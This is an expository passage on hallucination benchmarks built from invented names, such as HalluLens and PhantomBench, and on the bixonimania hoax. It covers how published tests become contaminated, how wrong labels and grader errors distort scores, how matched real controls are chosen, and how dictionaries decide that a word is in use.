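A grader written for unknown names, like those of *HalluLens* and *PhantomBench*, would misjudge these replies. A good answer about bixonimania now names its inventor, describes its supposed symptoms and explains why it was invented, so a grader that only checks for abstention could mark it as a hallucination. The same grader might pass "not yet a widely recognised diagnosis", even though that reply implies the disease is real. The test therefore needs a new answer key that separates describing the invention from endorsing it. Even with that key, the question now measures whether a model has learned that the disease is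 fictitious rather than whether it notices a gap in its knowledge.

A tester cannot tell from how often the name "bixonimania" occurs in a corpus whether the texts present it as a real disease or as a fabrication. The article in *Cureus* uses the name as if it referred to a disease, while *Quo Vadis?* mentions it as an example of a fabrication. A corpus that ended in 2025 could contain the preprints and the *Cureus* article but none of the news coverage. A model trained on it might be more likely to treat bixonimania as real than one trained a year earlier or later.

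Removing the preprints keeps new crawlers and hurried readers from finding them, but copies remain in older collections of web text. Removal also takes away the best evidence of the hoax, because the admissions were in the full text. A withdrawal notice that names the invention and links to an account of it would serve readers better than one that refers only to "non-authentic content".

### The ethics of planting false entities

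Osmanovic Thunström took several precautions. She told Scientific American that she had consulted physicians, patients and anyone else who might help make the experiment "as nondamaging as possible". She kept the number of posts small and ran no mass campaign. Upworthy adds that she worked closely with an ethics consultant. The condition was mild, and the preprints contained many clues, for anyone who read them, that it was invented.

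The main argument for the experiment is that it tested the whole chain the public relies on. Preprint servers, search engines, chatbots and peer reviewers each had a chance to stop an obvious fake, and a laboratory test would not have shown that they failed. People with worse motives can plant false medical claims without any clues that they are fake, so it is useful to expose the weakness with a harmless claim.

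But how harmless it was depends on whether people saw the clues. These were jokes in the body of the preprints, and the chatbots described the disease without repeating them. If, as Osmanovic Thunström hypothesized, AI systems repeat material that no careful reader would believe, clues in the text could not protect people who asked those systems for advice. The first preprint claimed that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after two weeks with blue-light glasses. A person with an eye infection who received that advice might have bought glasses and put off seeing a doctor. The press accounts describe no such case, but one would be difficult to detect.

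Research ethics has no settled way of dealing with this kind of risk. Zivony, Kardosh and colleagues note that guidelines on harmful research have historically focused on study participants. Chatbot users with sore eyes were not participants and could not consent. A similar question arose in 2015, when the journalist John Bohannon ran a deliberately flawed diet study to expose careless science reporting. The Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a health law centre at Harvard, argued that if a university researcher bound by the usual US rules had carried out the sting, an ethics board would have had to review all of it. As a journalist, Bohannon was not legally required to seek that review.

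The experiment's length is harder to defend than its idea. Chatbots were already repeating the story in April 2024, before the second preprint went online, and that preprint later ended up in a medical journal. The name stayed in circulation for almost two more years. With a planned end date, or a rule to reveal the hoax as soon as a chatbot repeated it, the experiment would have answered its original question with less harm, and *Cureus* would probably have avoided a retraction.

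Most tests don't require publishing a fake. To find out whether a model repeats a ridiculous preprint's claims as fact, a researcher can put the preprint in a private collection that only the test model can search. To study training, a researcher can train two small models that are identical except that only one has the preprint in its corpus. These experiments would also separate learning from retrieval, which the public experiment did not. They cannot show whether a commercial crawler or a journal's reviewers would let the fake through. Researchers studying that question have a stronger case for publishing one, provided that the false claim could not affect anyone's medical treatment.

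## How publishing a test contaminates it, and what new or hidden items can fix

Osmanovic Thunström put bixonimania online to see whether AI systems would pick it up. People who build tests with invented entities don't want AI systems to pick them up, but they often publish the entities' names because other researchers need them to repeat the test and check its labels. Publication can lead to contamination, which means that the test's items, or text about them, appear in a model's training corpus or in search results it retrieves during the test.

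### From a data file to the next model

Jung and Gonen have already published the term "levamisole dermatitis" in their paper, and announced that they would release the *PhantomBench* list and the program that makes the names. Researchers who download such a list may copy it into their own repositories or build new tests from it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 42.6% took at least some of their items from existing tests. They warn that reuse makes the items more likely to appear in training data.

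Web crawlers then collect the pages, and developers select text from the crawls for their next model. Some developers try to leave out known tests, but a copy under another title or a blog post that quotes three names can easily get through. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that items can reach a model without any crawl. For example, a new model trained on an older model's output may pick up what the older one had learned about a test.

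Xu and colleagues traced several test questions that they had found in web text and identified four ways a question can end up there. The test's makers may have taken it from the web, another test or an online quiz may have reused it, a blog or paper may have quoted it as an example, or the same wording may appear by coincidence. Xu and colleagues also found a question from OpenbookQA, a school science test, in a research paper in the Pile. The question asks what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, and the paper includes the answer, a gecko.

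Names invented from scratch should not come from the web, and a chance match is a collision. The main risks are borrowing and quotation. Quotation may be the greater risk because it is hard to explain this kind of test without giving examples. People who write about *PhantomBench* will probably quote examples from its paper, so those names are likely to become much better known than the rest of the list.

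Publishing models' replies to a test can also contaminate later models. Gemma 3 12B accepted most of the *PhantomBench* names as real, so a published log of its answers would contain tens of thousands of fluent descriptions of things that do not exist, including the train crash in North Tarrytown.

### Passing from memory and failing from familiarity

Contamination can move a score in either direction. If a model was trained on the *PhantomBench* list and an explanation of what it is, it can correctly answer from its training data that researchers made up "levamisole dermatitis". As with bixonimania, that answer doesn't show what the model does when it has no information. Its score improves even if it still fabricates details about every unfamiliar name outside the test.

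A model trained on the log of Gemma's replies could go wrong in the opposite way. Its training data would present the Delta crash as a real event, so it might repeat the location and fail. The failure wouldn't show that the model fabricates answers when it lacks information, because the false information was in its training data.

A name may also appear without explanation, for example in a bare list of questions. The model then has slight exposure to the name but no information about it. An experiment by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, suggests that such exposure encourages guessing. They asked models 350 short questions, using the same wording for artworks and research papers they had invented as for real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the invented works.

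Fan and colleagues' explanation is that an obscure work usually leaves some trace in the training corpus, so the model has a chance of guessing correctly, while a made-up work leaves none. A result from Bang and colleagues fits this explanation. They set their invented businesses and events in places that books mention rarely, moderately often or very often, and models accepted the most names in the middle group. (One sentence of their paper gives the reverse, but their explanation and appendix make the direction clear.)

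If this is right, a few stray mentions could lead models to guess about an invented name they would otherwise reject. The evidence is indirect, because neither experiment changed how often a model had seen a particular name. A direct test would train copies of one small model on corpora that contain the same invented name zero, one, ten or a hundred times, and compare how often each copy accepts the name.

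Some names may become easier to reject and others harder, and the two effects can cancel out. A test can therefore be contaminated even if its score stays steady from one generation of models to the next.

### How much of an ordinary test is online

Xu and colleagues measured the exposure of 24 widely used tests. They took each question, cut out every 50-character stretch that begins at the start of a word, and searched several large corpora for each stretch. The score for a question is

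η = (stretches found in the corpus) / (all stretches in the question)

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. For tests with more than 1,000 questions, they sampled 1,000. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in five of the tests. DCLM-baseline is a corpus of about 17 terabytes of filtered web text.

| Test | Year | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Crawl of January 2025 | Crawl of February 2025 |
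|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2018 | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 2020 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2021 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2023 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Nearly a third of ARC-Challenge questions and more than a quarter of MMLU questions were in the DCLM-baseline corpus. Across all the tests, 82.6% of the contaminated questions in that corpus appeared with the correct answer in the test's format.

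Xu and colleagues conclude that newer tests start out clean and gradually become contaminated. The zeros for GPQA and AIME 2024 are weak evidence for this, because the two older corpora end before either test existed. The later figures are more informative but small, at four and then nine of GPQA's 448 questions, and three and then one of AIME 2024's 30. A single crawl also covers only part of the web, so a developer who combines many years of crawls will probably take in more of a test than any one crawl contains.

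MMLU's 13.2% overlap with the Pile has a different cause. The test and the corpus both came out in 2020, so the test had little time to leak into the corpus. Most of the overlap probably consists of exam questions that were already online when MMLU's makers collected them.

The results also depend on how researchers search. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine and then the index of Common Crawl, and found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in six multiple-choice tests had leaked. Models did significantly better on the leaked questions in ARC and in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But Xu and colleagues found no leaked HellaSwag questions in any of their corpora. Their method finds only exact matches, so it may have missed copies with small changes.

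Exposure doesn't always raise scores. The same 2023 report found that leaked questions made little difference on MMLU. But Al-Lawati and colleagues report that some models' accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 13% when researchers replaced the public questions with new, unpublished ones of the same kind.

None of the 24 tests that Xu and colleagues checked consists of invented entities, so the percentages can't be carried over to *HypoTermQA* or *PhantomBench*. The method would also need changing, because it relies on 50-character stretches and a question like "What does 'levamisole dermatitis' mean?" has only 39 characters. A tester would have to count occurrences of the name itself.

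Checking for leaks is in one respect easier with invented names than with ordinary questions. An invented name starts with no search matches, so any later match deserves a look. It could be a leaked copy of the test, a page about a real thing that has since taken the name, or an older document that the first search did not cover. A person usually has to read the page to tell which.

### How exposure becomes recall

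A model can be trained on a text and remember nothing of it. To study what models do remember, *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) trained them on documents about invented events. GPT-4o wrote premises for 100 events, expanded each into a structured sheet of people, places and other details, and then used each sheet to write documents in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers tested models only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document.

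They then further trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. The models got better at answering multiple-choice questions about the events, although they had never seen the questions, and larger models improved more. Models trained on web text alone did not improve on these questions.

The training documents describe the events as real, so this experiment is relevant to models that fail because they have absorbed false information. It doesn't show how well a model learns that something is made up. Testing that would require training documents that identify the events as made up, as news reports now do for bixonimania.

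Models trained on the structured sheets memorised them almost perfectly but improved the least on the questions, while models trained on the varied documents improved more. Similarly, a data file with thousands of bare names might teach a model less than a few blog posts that discuss some of them. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues used only about 66 sheets and repeated them far more often than the documents, so the smaller gain may come from the lack of variety as much as from the format.

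In the experiment, the fiction also made up one part in twenty of the training text, a much larger share than any test list would. If each *PhantomBench* name takes about five tokens, the full list is about 300,000 tokens, or roughly one part in a hundred million of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen 3. A single copy of a list may therefore have very little effect, and the names to worry about are those that many people copy and discuss.

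Kirchenbauer and colleagues also kept some events out of training entirely. Accuracy on questions about these events rose almost as much as it did for events the models had read about. The researchers could not tell how much of this gain came from learning facts and how much from picking up the style of GPT-4o's fiction. They also suspect that the invented events overlap more than they intended. Whatever the cause, training on some of a generator's output improved performance on output the models had never seen, so generating more items of the same kind may not fix a leaked test.

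Their check for word-for-word memorisation could help testers who cannot search a model's training data. They gave a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it could produce the last 50 tokens exactly. Models almost never managed this with documents they had not been trained on. A tester could give a model the first part of a published list and see whether it continues with the next names in order. Success would be strong evidence that the model had seen the list, but failure would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because models can learn facts from a text without being able to recite it.

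### When a model searches during the test

A model with web access can find a test while taking it, even if the test was not in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this leakage in AI systems that search and read the web over many steps. At the first level, the search results include links that reveal the test's name or the question's number. At the second, the system retrieves a page with the question's exact wording but no answer. At the third, it retrieves a page with the answer.

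A link to the test can give away the answer when the entity is invented, because every item has the same label, "does not exist". A model that searches for "levamisole dermatitis" and sees a link to *PhantomBench* can infer the answer without opening the page. With an ordinary question, a link to the test is only a warning sign.

Finding that page would be the best outcome for someone who wanted to know what the term meant, but most made-up names that people come across have no page explaining who invented them. A high score that depends on such pages is weak evidence of how the model would handle a name from a scam or a garbled document.

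More often, the search finds nothing relevant. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search before they answer, and that this helps them abstain, probably because there are no matches. They report this as an impression and give no figures. If they are right, the test measures how a model interprets an empty search, which is a useful skill but different from noticing a gap in its own knowledge. An empty search can also mislead, because a search for a real but unrecorded repair shop finds nothing either.

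Search engines also rarely return no results. A search for "levamisole dermatitis" brings up articles about rashes from levamisole, and a model could use them to write a well-referenced account of a term that nobody uses.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of search in the main part of *HalluHard*, where models had to cite sources for their claims about real subjects. On questions about research papers, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Search was therefore much better at preventing faulty references than at preventing models from making up what a source contained. On legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2, whose overall error rate was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it.

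These results come from late-2025 models and do not involve invented entities. To measure how search affects an acceptance rate, a tester can run the same names with search on and off, and record the pages the model retrieved.

### Fresh names for every run

The most direct remedy is to use each set of names only once. Bang and colleagues designed *HalluLens* to generate a new set for each evaluation, so a model can't have seen the list in training or find it on the web. This also largely removes label drift, because a name created and tested on the same day has little time to become the name of something real.

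The price is reproducibility, as Bang and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can repeat a run exactly unless the testers keep the names, and two runs will differ by chance. One run uses 650 names of businesses, events and products. If a model's true acceptance rate is 15%, the standard error for a single run is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 650) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

and two runs with different names will differ by more than about four points one time in twenty. A model that goes from 17% to 14% between two runs may not have changed at all.

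Bang and colleagues report that the rankings and trends among their 13 models held across three sets. This is good evidence that the method can separate models that are far apart, but weaker evidence that it can separate close pairs, such as Claude 3 Haiku at 10.43% and Qwen 2.5 14B at 11.16%, whose order could easily change with a new set. To compare two such models fairly, testers should give them the same names.

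The method for inventing names also has to stay the same. When a single model invented all the names, acceptance rates depended on the model used. Names from Llama 3.1 405B were harder than the others for both GPT-4o and Llama itself. Rotating three models reduces this effect, and when Bang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet in the rotation, the three models they compared ranked in the same order. But acceptance rates can change even when the ranking doesn't, so a fall in acceptance over several years could come from a change in the models that write the names.

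Such changes are sometimes unavoidable, because companies withdraw old models. *TruthfulQA*, a test of common misconceptions, originally used a version of GPT-3 to grade answers. As Bang and colleagues point out, that model is no longer available, and few researchers now grade this way.

New names can still match real ones, and each new set contains whatever errors the automatic check misses. People can correct a fixed public list as they find mistakes. But if a generated name like "Octave of Florian" turns out to be real, and the set is used once and discarded, a model may lose a point for a correct answer without anyone noticing.

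### Public generators and private lists

A compromise is to publish the generator and keep its output secret. Other researchers can then inspect the method and produce comparable names, while crawlers find only the program. Jung and Gonen present their program partly as a way to keep the test usable without a fixed list that might enter future training data. Since they also planned to release their list, anyone who wants unpublished names has to run the program again, preferably on different source terms, and keep the results private.

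This protects the individual names but not the generator's patterns. The *PhantomBench* program makes blends such as "entermolecule" and gives some events dates as late as 2299. A developer could generate a million names with it and train a model to reject them all. The model would probably do very well on the next batch without having seen any of the names in it. A model could also learn these patterns by accident from published examples, as the results for unseen events in *FictionalQA* suggest.

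Testers can look for this by mixing in rare real names from the same field. They also need invented names from a second, unrelated generator, because if the first generator's names share a recognisable pattern, a trained model can reject them and still accept the real ones. A model that rejects nearly all the first generator's names but accepts many of the second's has probably learned the first generator's style.

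If one organisation keeps the whole list private and runs the test for everyone, the method stays secret too. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that this makes independent verification harder, and the objection is especially strong for invented entities. For example, readers could not discover that the Octave of Florian is a real feast if Jung and Gonen had not printed the name. Only the owner of a private list can find real entities included by mistake, and the owner may have no specialist in medieval chant.

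A private list is also hard to keep secret. Whenever a tester asks a model on a company's servers about a name, the company receives that name and may use it in any way its terms of use allow. Testers can reduce this risk by using each name only a few times, but then they have to keep replacing names, which makes results hard to compare over time, just as with fresh names.

Hiding a list does not stop label drift. For example, keeping "Wolf" secret would hardly have kept the makers of the X-ray system from choosing the same name.

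### Marker strings and unreadable releases

Some test-makers publish their items with a marker, a long random string that occurs nowhere else, and ask developers to exclude any document containing it from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, does this. The marker can also help detect whether such documents were used in training, because a model that can complete the string from its first few characters has almost certainly been trained on a document that contains it.

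A marker is easy to add and leaves the test public. But it works only if developers filter for it and copies of the test keep it, and someone who quotes three invented names in a blog post probably won't include a random string. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. Even if a model can recite the marker, that doesn't prove it has seen the items, since the string can also appear in discussions of the marker.

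Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a technical barrier instead of a request. When a language model reads a question, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, which it stores and uses to write the reply. The model can answer from these numbers alone, but ordinary training needs the text. The researchers therefore suggest publishing the numbers for one widely used model and withholding the text. Testers would convert the numbers for other models with methods developed for comparing how different models represent the same thing.

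Invented names look like a hard case for this proposal. A model that declines to describe something usually repeats its name ("I'm not aware of a condition called levamisole dermatitis"), so anyone who ran the test could read the hidden names in the replies. The conversion between models is approximate, which may be good enough for a question about credit periods but could turn an unfamiliar name into a similar real one. And outsiders who can't read the names can't check whether any have come into use.

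### Fictitious worlds

A tester can also invent a whole world and supply its rules. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write a 342,069-token description of a world with its own physics, in which, for example, a "Rubescent Decay Field" governs red objects. A model must find a safe order for handling a set of objects. Random orders score 0.5 on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.441 without the rules. Sathi and Tiwari conclude that the model's knowledge of real physics interfered.

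They then trained small models on the description. The best ones gained between 0.18 and 0.26, and did about as well on 183 new scenes as on 70 that had appeared in the training text, so they had learned rules they could apply and not just memorised the scenes. This kind of test easily separates new learning from what a model already knew, but it protects against contamination only for a while. Sathi and Tiwari write that their physics cannot appear in any model's training data, but they also plan to release it publicly, after which the claim will hold only for models trained earlier.

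*ORDER* tests whether models can learn invented rules, not whether they abstain. A test of abstention could use the same idea by describing an invented world in the question. For example, a tester might give the model a complete list of the seven towns on an imaginary island, then ask for the population of a town not on the list. The label "non-existent" would be true by definition, and would stay true even if someone founded a real town with that name. Such a test would also meet Liu and colleagues' requirement that a test state which world it refers to.

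Such a test measures how carefully a model reads, which is a separate skill. Bang and colleagues' *HalluLens* treats it as one, using an existing test called *FaithEval*. Some of that test's questions have no answer in the accompanying text, and models often give a confident wrong answer anyway. A model that learned to handle these questions perfectly might still describe the Delta train crash, because that question doesn't come with a complete list of train crashes.

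## What wrong labels do to scores

Some names in a test may be real, because the makers' search missed them or because they came into use later. A model may also have learned from leaked copies of the test that other names are fake. Both kinds of name count towards the model's acceptance rate, even though they don't show what it does when it has no information.

### A formula for the observed rate

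Let e be the share of names that are real, and m the share that the model has memorised as fake and so never accepts. The remaining share, 1 − e − m, is sound. If the model accepts sound names at a rate h and answers questions about the real ones at a rate a, then

observed rate = (1 − e − m)h + e·a

Suppose that 3% of the names are real, and that the model answers questions about 90% of those and has memorised none. If its true rate for invented names is 40%, the measured rate will be 0.97 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.90, or 41.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If its true rate is 2%, the measured rate will be about 4.6%, more than twice the true figure, and even a perfect model, with a true rate of 0%, would score 2.7%.

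Label errors therefore matter most for the best models, and they can put two good models in the wrong order. With the same 3% of real names, a model with a true rate of 1% that answers 90% of the questions about real names scores 3.7%. A model with a true rate of 2% that answers only 30% of those questions scores 2.8%. The second model looks better because it answers fewer questions about the real names.

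Testers can solve the formula for h, but the precision of the result depends on how well they know e. If a is 90% and they know only that e is between 1% and 5%, an observed rate of 41.5% means a true rate between 38.9% and 41.0%. An observed rate of 4.6% means a true rate between 0.1% and 3.7%.

An error rate of 3% is realistic for tests in general. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten popular test sets, none of which used invented entities. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked.

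Wrong labels do more damage when scores are high. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 15 older tests on which leading models made few mistakes in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* In most of them, faults in the test accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. These faults also hid real failures, because researchers had tended to attribute the models' remaining errors to the tests.

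In *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 405B accepted 2.28% of the invented businesses, events and products as real. If 1% of those names were in fact real and the model described 90% of them, those descriptions would account for 0.9 percentage points, or about two-fifths, of the 2.28%. The effect would probably be smaller, because the model refused more than half of *HalluLens*'s short factual questions and so might describe fewer than 90% of the real names.

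### When the errors cancel out

Real names usually raise the score and memorised names lower it, so the two can hide each other. Suppose that a model's true rate is 20%, that 5% of the names are real, that it answers questions about 90% of those, and that it has memorised 17.5% of the names as fake. The observed rate is

0.775 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.155 + 0.045 = 0.20

The score is exactly right, even though 22.5% of the names no longer test anything. The errors cancel whenever e(a − h) = m·h, so a score that stays at 20% from one year to the next is no evidence that the test is still valid.

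The formula simplifies in several ways. It uses one acceptance rate for all sound names, although the names that people quote and models memorise may be more convincing than the rest. It does not cover borderline cases such as "levamisole dermatitis", or a name like "Wolf" that is both a documented invention and the name of something real. It also assumes that exposure to the test always helps the model. If a model has learned false descriptions of some names, the formula needs a separate term for those names, with a high acceptance rate.

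The share e must also use the same weighting as the score. Suppose 10% of the 340 holiday names in *PhantomBench* are real feasts. These 34 names are only 0.05% of the list, but they count as 0.6% of the published averages, which give each of the 17 sources equal weight.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

As the example of "Wolf" showed, e and m depend on the model as well as the list, so an old and a new model given the same list are not taking the same test.

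The next table shows how wrong labels could affect the scores of three hypothetical models. Each model answers questions about 90% of the real names it encounters.

| Model | True rate | Real names | Memorised names | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested when the list is new | 5% | 1% | 0% | 5.85% |
| Later model that has improved | 3% | 5% | 0% | 7.35% |
| Later model that has got worse | 8% | 1% | 50% | 4.82% |

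Wrong labels can make an improved model appear to have got worse, or the reverse. If the old model is still available, testers can avoid this problem by giving the old and new models names that neither has seen.

No study seems to have measured this effect with invented entities, but there is evidence from ordinary questions. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took questions whose answers change over time from five well-known tests and looked up the current answers. One test, for example, still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Depending on the test, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to such questions were out of date by July 2025. (The lookup was itself only about 90% accurate.)

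They then put the questions to eight models released in 2023 and 2024. In 8% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the test, the model gave the current answer and the test marked it wrong. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens more often with newer models, but their figures support that only weakly. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B both came out in July 2024, yet on one test the rate was 24% for GPT-4o mini and 11% for Llama. The extent of a model's knowledge seems to matter at least as much as its release date.

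Some impossible requests can never go out of date. *Refusing the Impossible* separates things that can never exist, such as a program that losslessly shrinks every file, from things that do not exist yet, such as an unregistered software package. The two test different abilities. The rate at which models went along with theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest, but for plausible non-existent packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. Testers therefore can't keep a list of invented names valid by replacing them with mathematical impossibilities, because the new list would test a different ability.

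### What counts as abstaining

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on how the grader classifies replies. Jung and Gonen distinguish five types of abstention in *PhantomBench*. The sample replies below are made up and concern "pericline circuit", one of the benchmark's invented scientific terms.

| Type | What the model does | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Admits that it doesn't know | "I have no information about this term" |
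| Alternative | Suggests that the user meant something else | "You may mean a peripheral circuit" |
| Context | Asks for more information | "Where did you come across it?" |
| Decompose | Guesses from the parts of the name | "Pericline is a mineral, so it may be a circuit that uses it" |
| Presume | Assumes that the thing exists but avoids the question | "It wasn't discovered in any one place" |

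The last type is a doubtful success, because the model hasn't recognized the name as unfamiliar. *HalluLens* would probably count it as a failure, since its grader judges whether the reply treats the thing as real. Acceptance rates from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

An abstention can also contain false information. Of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen inspected, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or invented. Those 11 are the 17.2% of abstentions mentioned earlier, but with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. If 17.2% of abstentions contained false information in a model with an acceptance rate of 7%, about 23% of all its replies would contain false information.

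*Refusing the Impossible* is stricter about replies that express doubt. It counts a reply as a hallucination if the model warns that a package may not exist but still writes code that uses it. Such replies made up about 19% of the hallucinations in the study. Counting them as abstentions would lower the overall hallucination rate on impossible requests from 54% to roughly 45%. This is only an estimate, because the grader and a human agreed on the type of hallucination in just 67% of cases.

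Models sometimes fail to finish their answers. MiniMax-M3 used up its output limit on reasoning for 28 of 361 requests, and *Refusing the Impossible* counts most such replies as hallucinations. Jung and Gonen exclude unfinished replies. With medium reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B finished only 24.5% of its replies about where an invented term came from, and accepted the term in 43.9% of those. Its acceptance rate across all replies would be 11% if every unfinished reply had been an abstention, and 86% if every one had been an acceptance.

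Graders make mistakes too, and these also matter most for the best models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the effect. Applied to acceptance rates, it is

observed rate = (true rate × share of acceptances that the grader recognises) + ((1 − true rate) × share of abstentions that it mistakes for acceptances)

If the grader is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, a true rate of 40% is measured as 41%, but a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.8%. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the two error rates from a sample of replies that people have also graded, and using them to correct the score.

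The *HalluLens* grader disagreed with people about 5% of the time overall. But it can't have misgraded 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's abstentions as acceptances, because that model's score for businesses, events and products was only 2.28%. The grader's error rate probably varies by model, since models decline in different ways. Claude models, for example, often described an invented species briefly and then added that they could say little more with confidence.

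In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two graders were both much better at judging Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to a set of biology questions than Gemma 3 12B's. A correction that assumed the same grader error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher. To compare two models, testers therefore need a human-graded sample of replies from each.

### Why a test needs matched real names

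A model can get a low acceptance rate by refusing nearly every question, so testers also need to measure how often it abstains on the same kind of question about real things. If they subtract that rate from its abstention rate on invented things, a model that refuses everything scores zero.

The result depends heavily on the choice of real questions. *HalluLens* includes short questions about precise facts in Wikipedia, such as who played the flute on a certain song, and requests for longer answers about better-known subjects. The table below shows the gap for each type, calculated from Bang and colleagues' figures (in per cent).

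| Model | Abstains on invented names | Refuses short questions | Gap | Refuses long questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93 | 57 | 36 | 9 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 83 | 4 | 23 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 4 | 54 | 0 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Llama 3.1 8B hardly distinguishes real subjects from invented ones when judged by the short questions, but does so better than GPT-4o when judged by the long ones. Neither set of questions is a proper match for the requests about invented names, because a model may be able to describe a song well but not name who played the flute on it. A proper match for "Tell me about the animal *Penapis lusitanica*" would be the same request about a real animal.

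Matching also has to cover each subject area. Gemma 2 9B's acceptance rate for *HalluLens*'s mixed names is 58.7%, but this includes a zero for medicines because the model refuses to discuss any medicines. Its average for animals, plants and bacteria is 78.3%.

*Refusing the Impossible* matches its solvable and impossible requests more closely. It includes solvable versions of 91 of its 270 impossible requests, changed as little as possible, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. The 17 models refused 31% of the impossible requests but only one of 1,547 solvable ones, so those refusals were not a sign of general caution.

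Famous real things make poor controls on their own, because even a very cautious model will recognise them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses 60 invented items and 55 real ones: 25 easy, 20 obscure and 10 that merely sound fake. Altering the model's internal activations raised its refusal rate from 40% to 73% on obvious fakes and from 13% to 60% on subtle ones. It also made the model wrongly refuse one of the obscure real items, an error that a test with only easy controls would have missed. But 20 obscure items are too few to show that this side effect is rare.

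### From non-existent to rare

Obscure controls are also a problem, because a model may have good reason to abstain on them. Jung and Gonen call a real name rare if it occurs at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus, and common if it occurs at least 500 times. Abstention on invented names accounts for about 57% of the variation in abstention on rare names, but only about 10% for common names (the squares of the correlations given earlier, 0.755 and 0.322). In most models, the mix of abstention types was also similar for invented and rare names.

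Models may still abstain much more often on one than on the other, since two rates can be correlated even when one is much higher. The 64 settings behind the correlations also come from only eight models, so they are weaker evidence than 64 independent settings would be.

Still, the result causes a problem when labels go out of date. Suppose somebody launches the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", one of the *PhantomBench* names, and five web pages about it enter the next model's training corpus. The name has gone from non-existent to rare, but the model will probably treat it much as before. A description of the festival may now be correct, though, so the grader has to check the facts.

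The score may not show that some names have become real. If a model accepts newly real names as often as invented ones, then a = h and the formula reduces to (1 − m)h, which does not depend on e. With a true rate of 2% and 3% of names real, the measured rate would be 2%, not the 4.6% calculated earlier. That calculation assumed that a model answers 90% of questions about real names, which is probably too high for most names that a search misses, because most of them are obscure. It is more reasonable for names like "Octave of Florian", whose meaning a model can work out.

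Testers who later find real names in a list therefore can't correct old scores just by counting those names. They also need each model's replies to the names, which they will have only if somebody saved them.

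## How dictionaries decide that a word is in use

Testers who recheck a list of invented names have to decide how much evidence is enough to show that people now use one of them. Dictionary editors make much the same decision about new words. They work from citations, which are dated records of a word in use that include the surrounding text and the source. Cambridge University Press' *What is a Dictionary?* traces the method to Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755. Johnson marked passages in hundreds of books, his assistants copied them onto slips of paper, and he used the slips to choose and define words.

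### From first sighting to entry

Dictionary publishers still have people read for new words. Readers work through lists of books, newspapers and trade journals, and editors also find words on menus, playbills and frozen dinner boxes. According to Oxford University Press (2008), readers for the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED) take words from almost anything that can be dated, including radio scripts and newsletters. The American publisher Merriam-Webster has nearly 17 million citations on file, according to its *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary*.

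*Exploiting linguistic knowledge to infer properties of neologisms* (Cook, 2010) describes two weaknesses of collecting examples by reading. Readers notice odd words more than ordinary ones. Until about 1980, an editor who suspected that a word was new also had to wait for somebody to come across another example. In 1987, *Collins COBUILD* became the first dictionary to rely entirely on a corpus, a collection of about 40 million words that its editors could search at any time.

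Software can also suggest candidates. *A Systematic Approach to the Selection of Neologisms* describes a system that collects text from the same sources every month and compares it with an older reference corpus. It ranks words by a statistic called log-likelihood. If a word occurs a times in the new text and b times in the reference corpus, and E₁ and E₂ are the counts to expect if it were equally common in both, then

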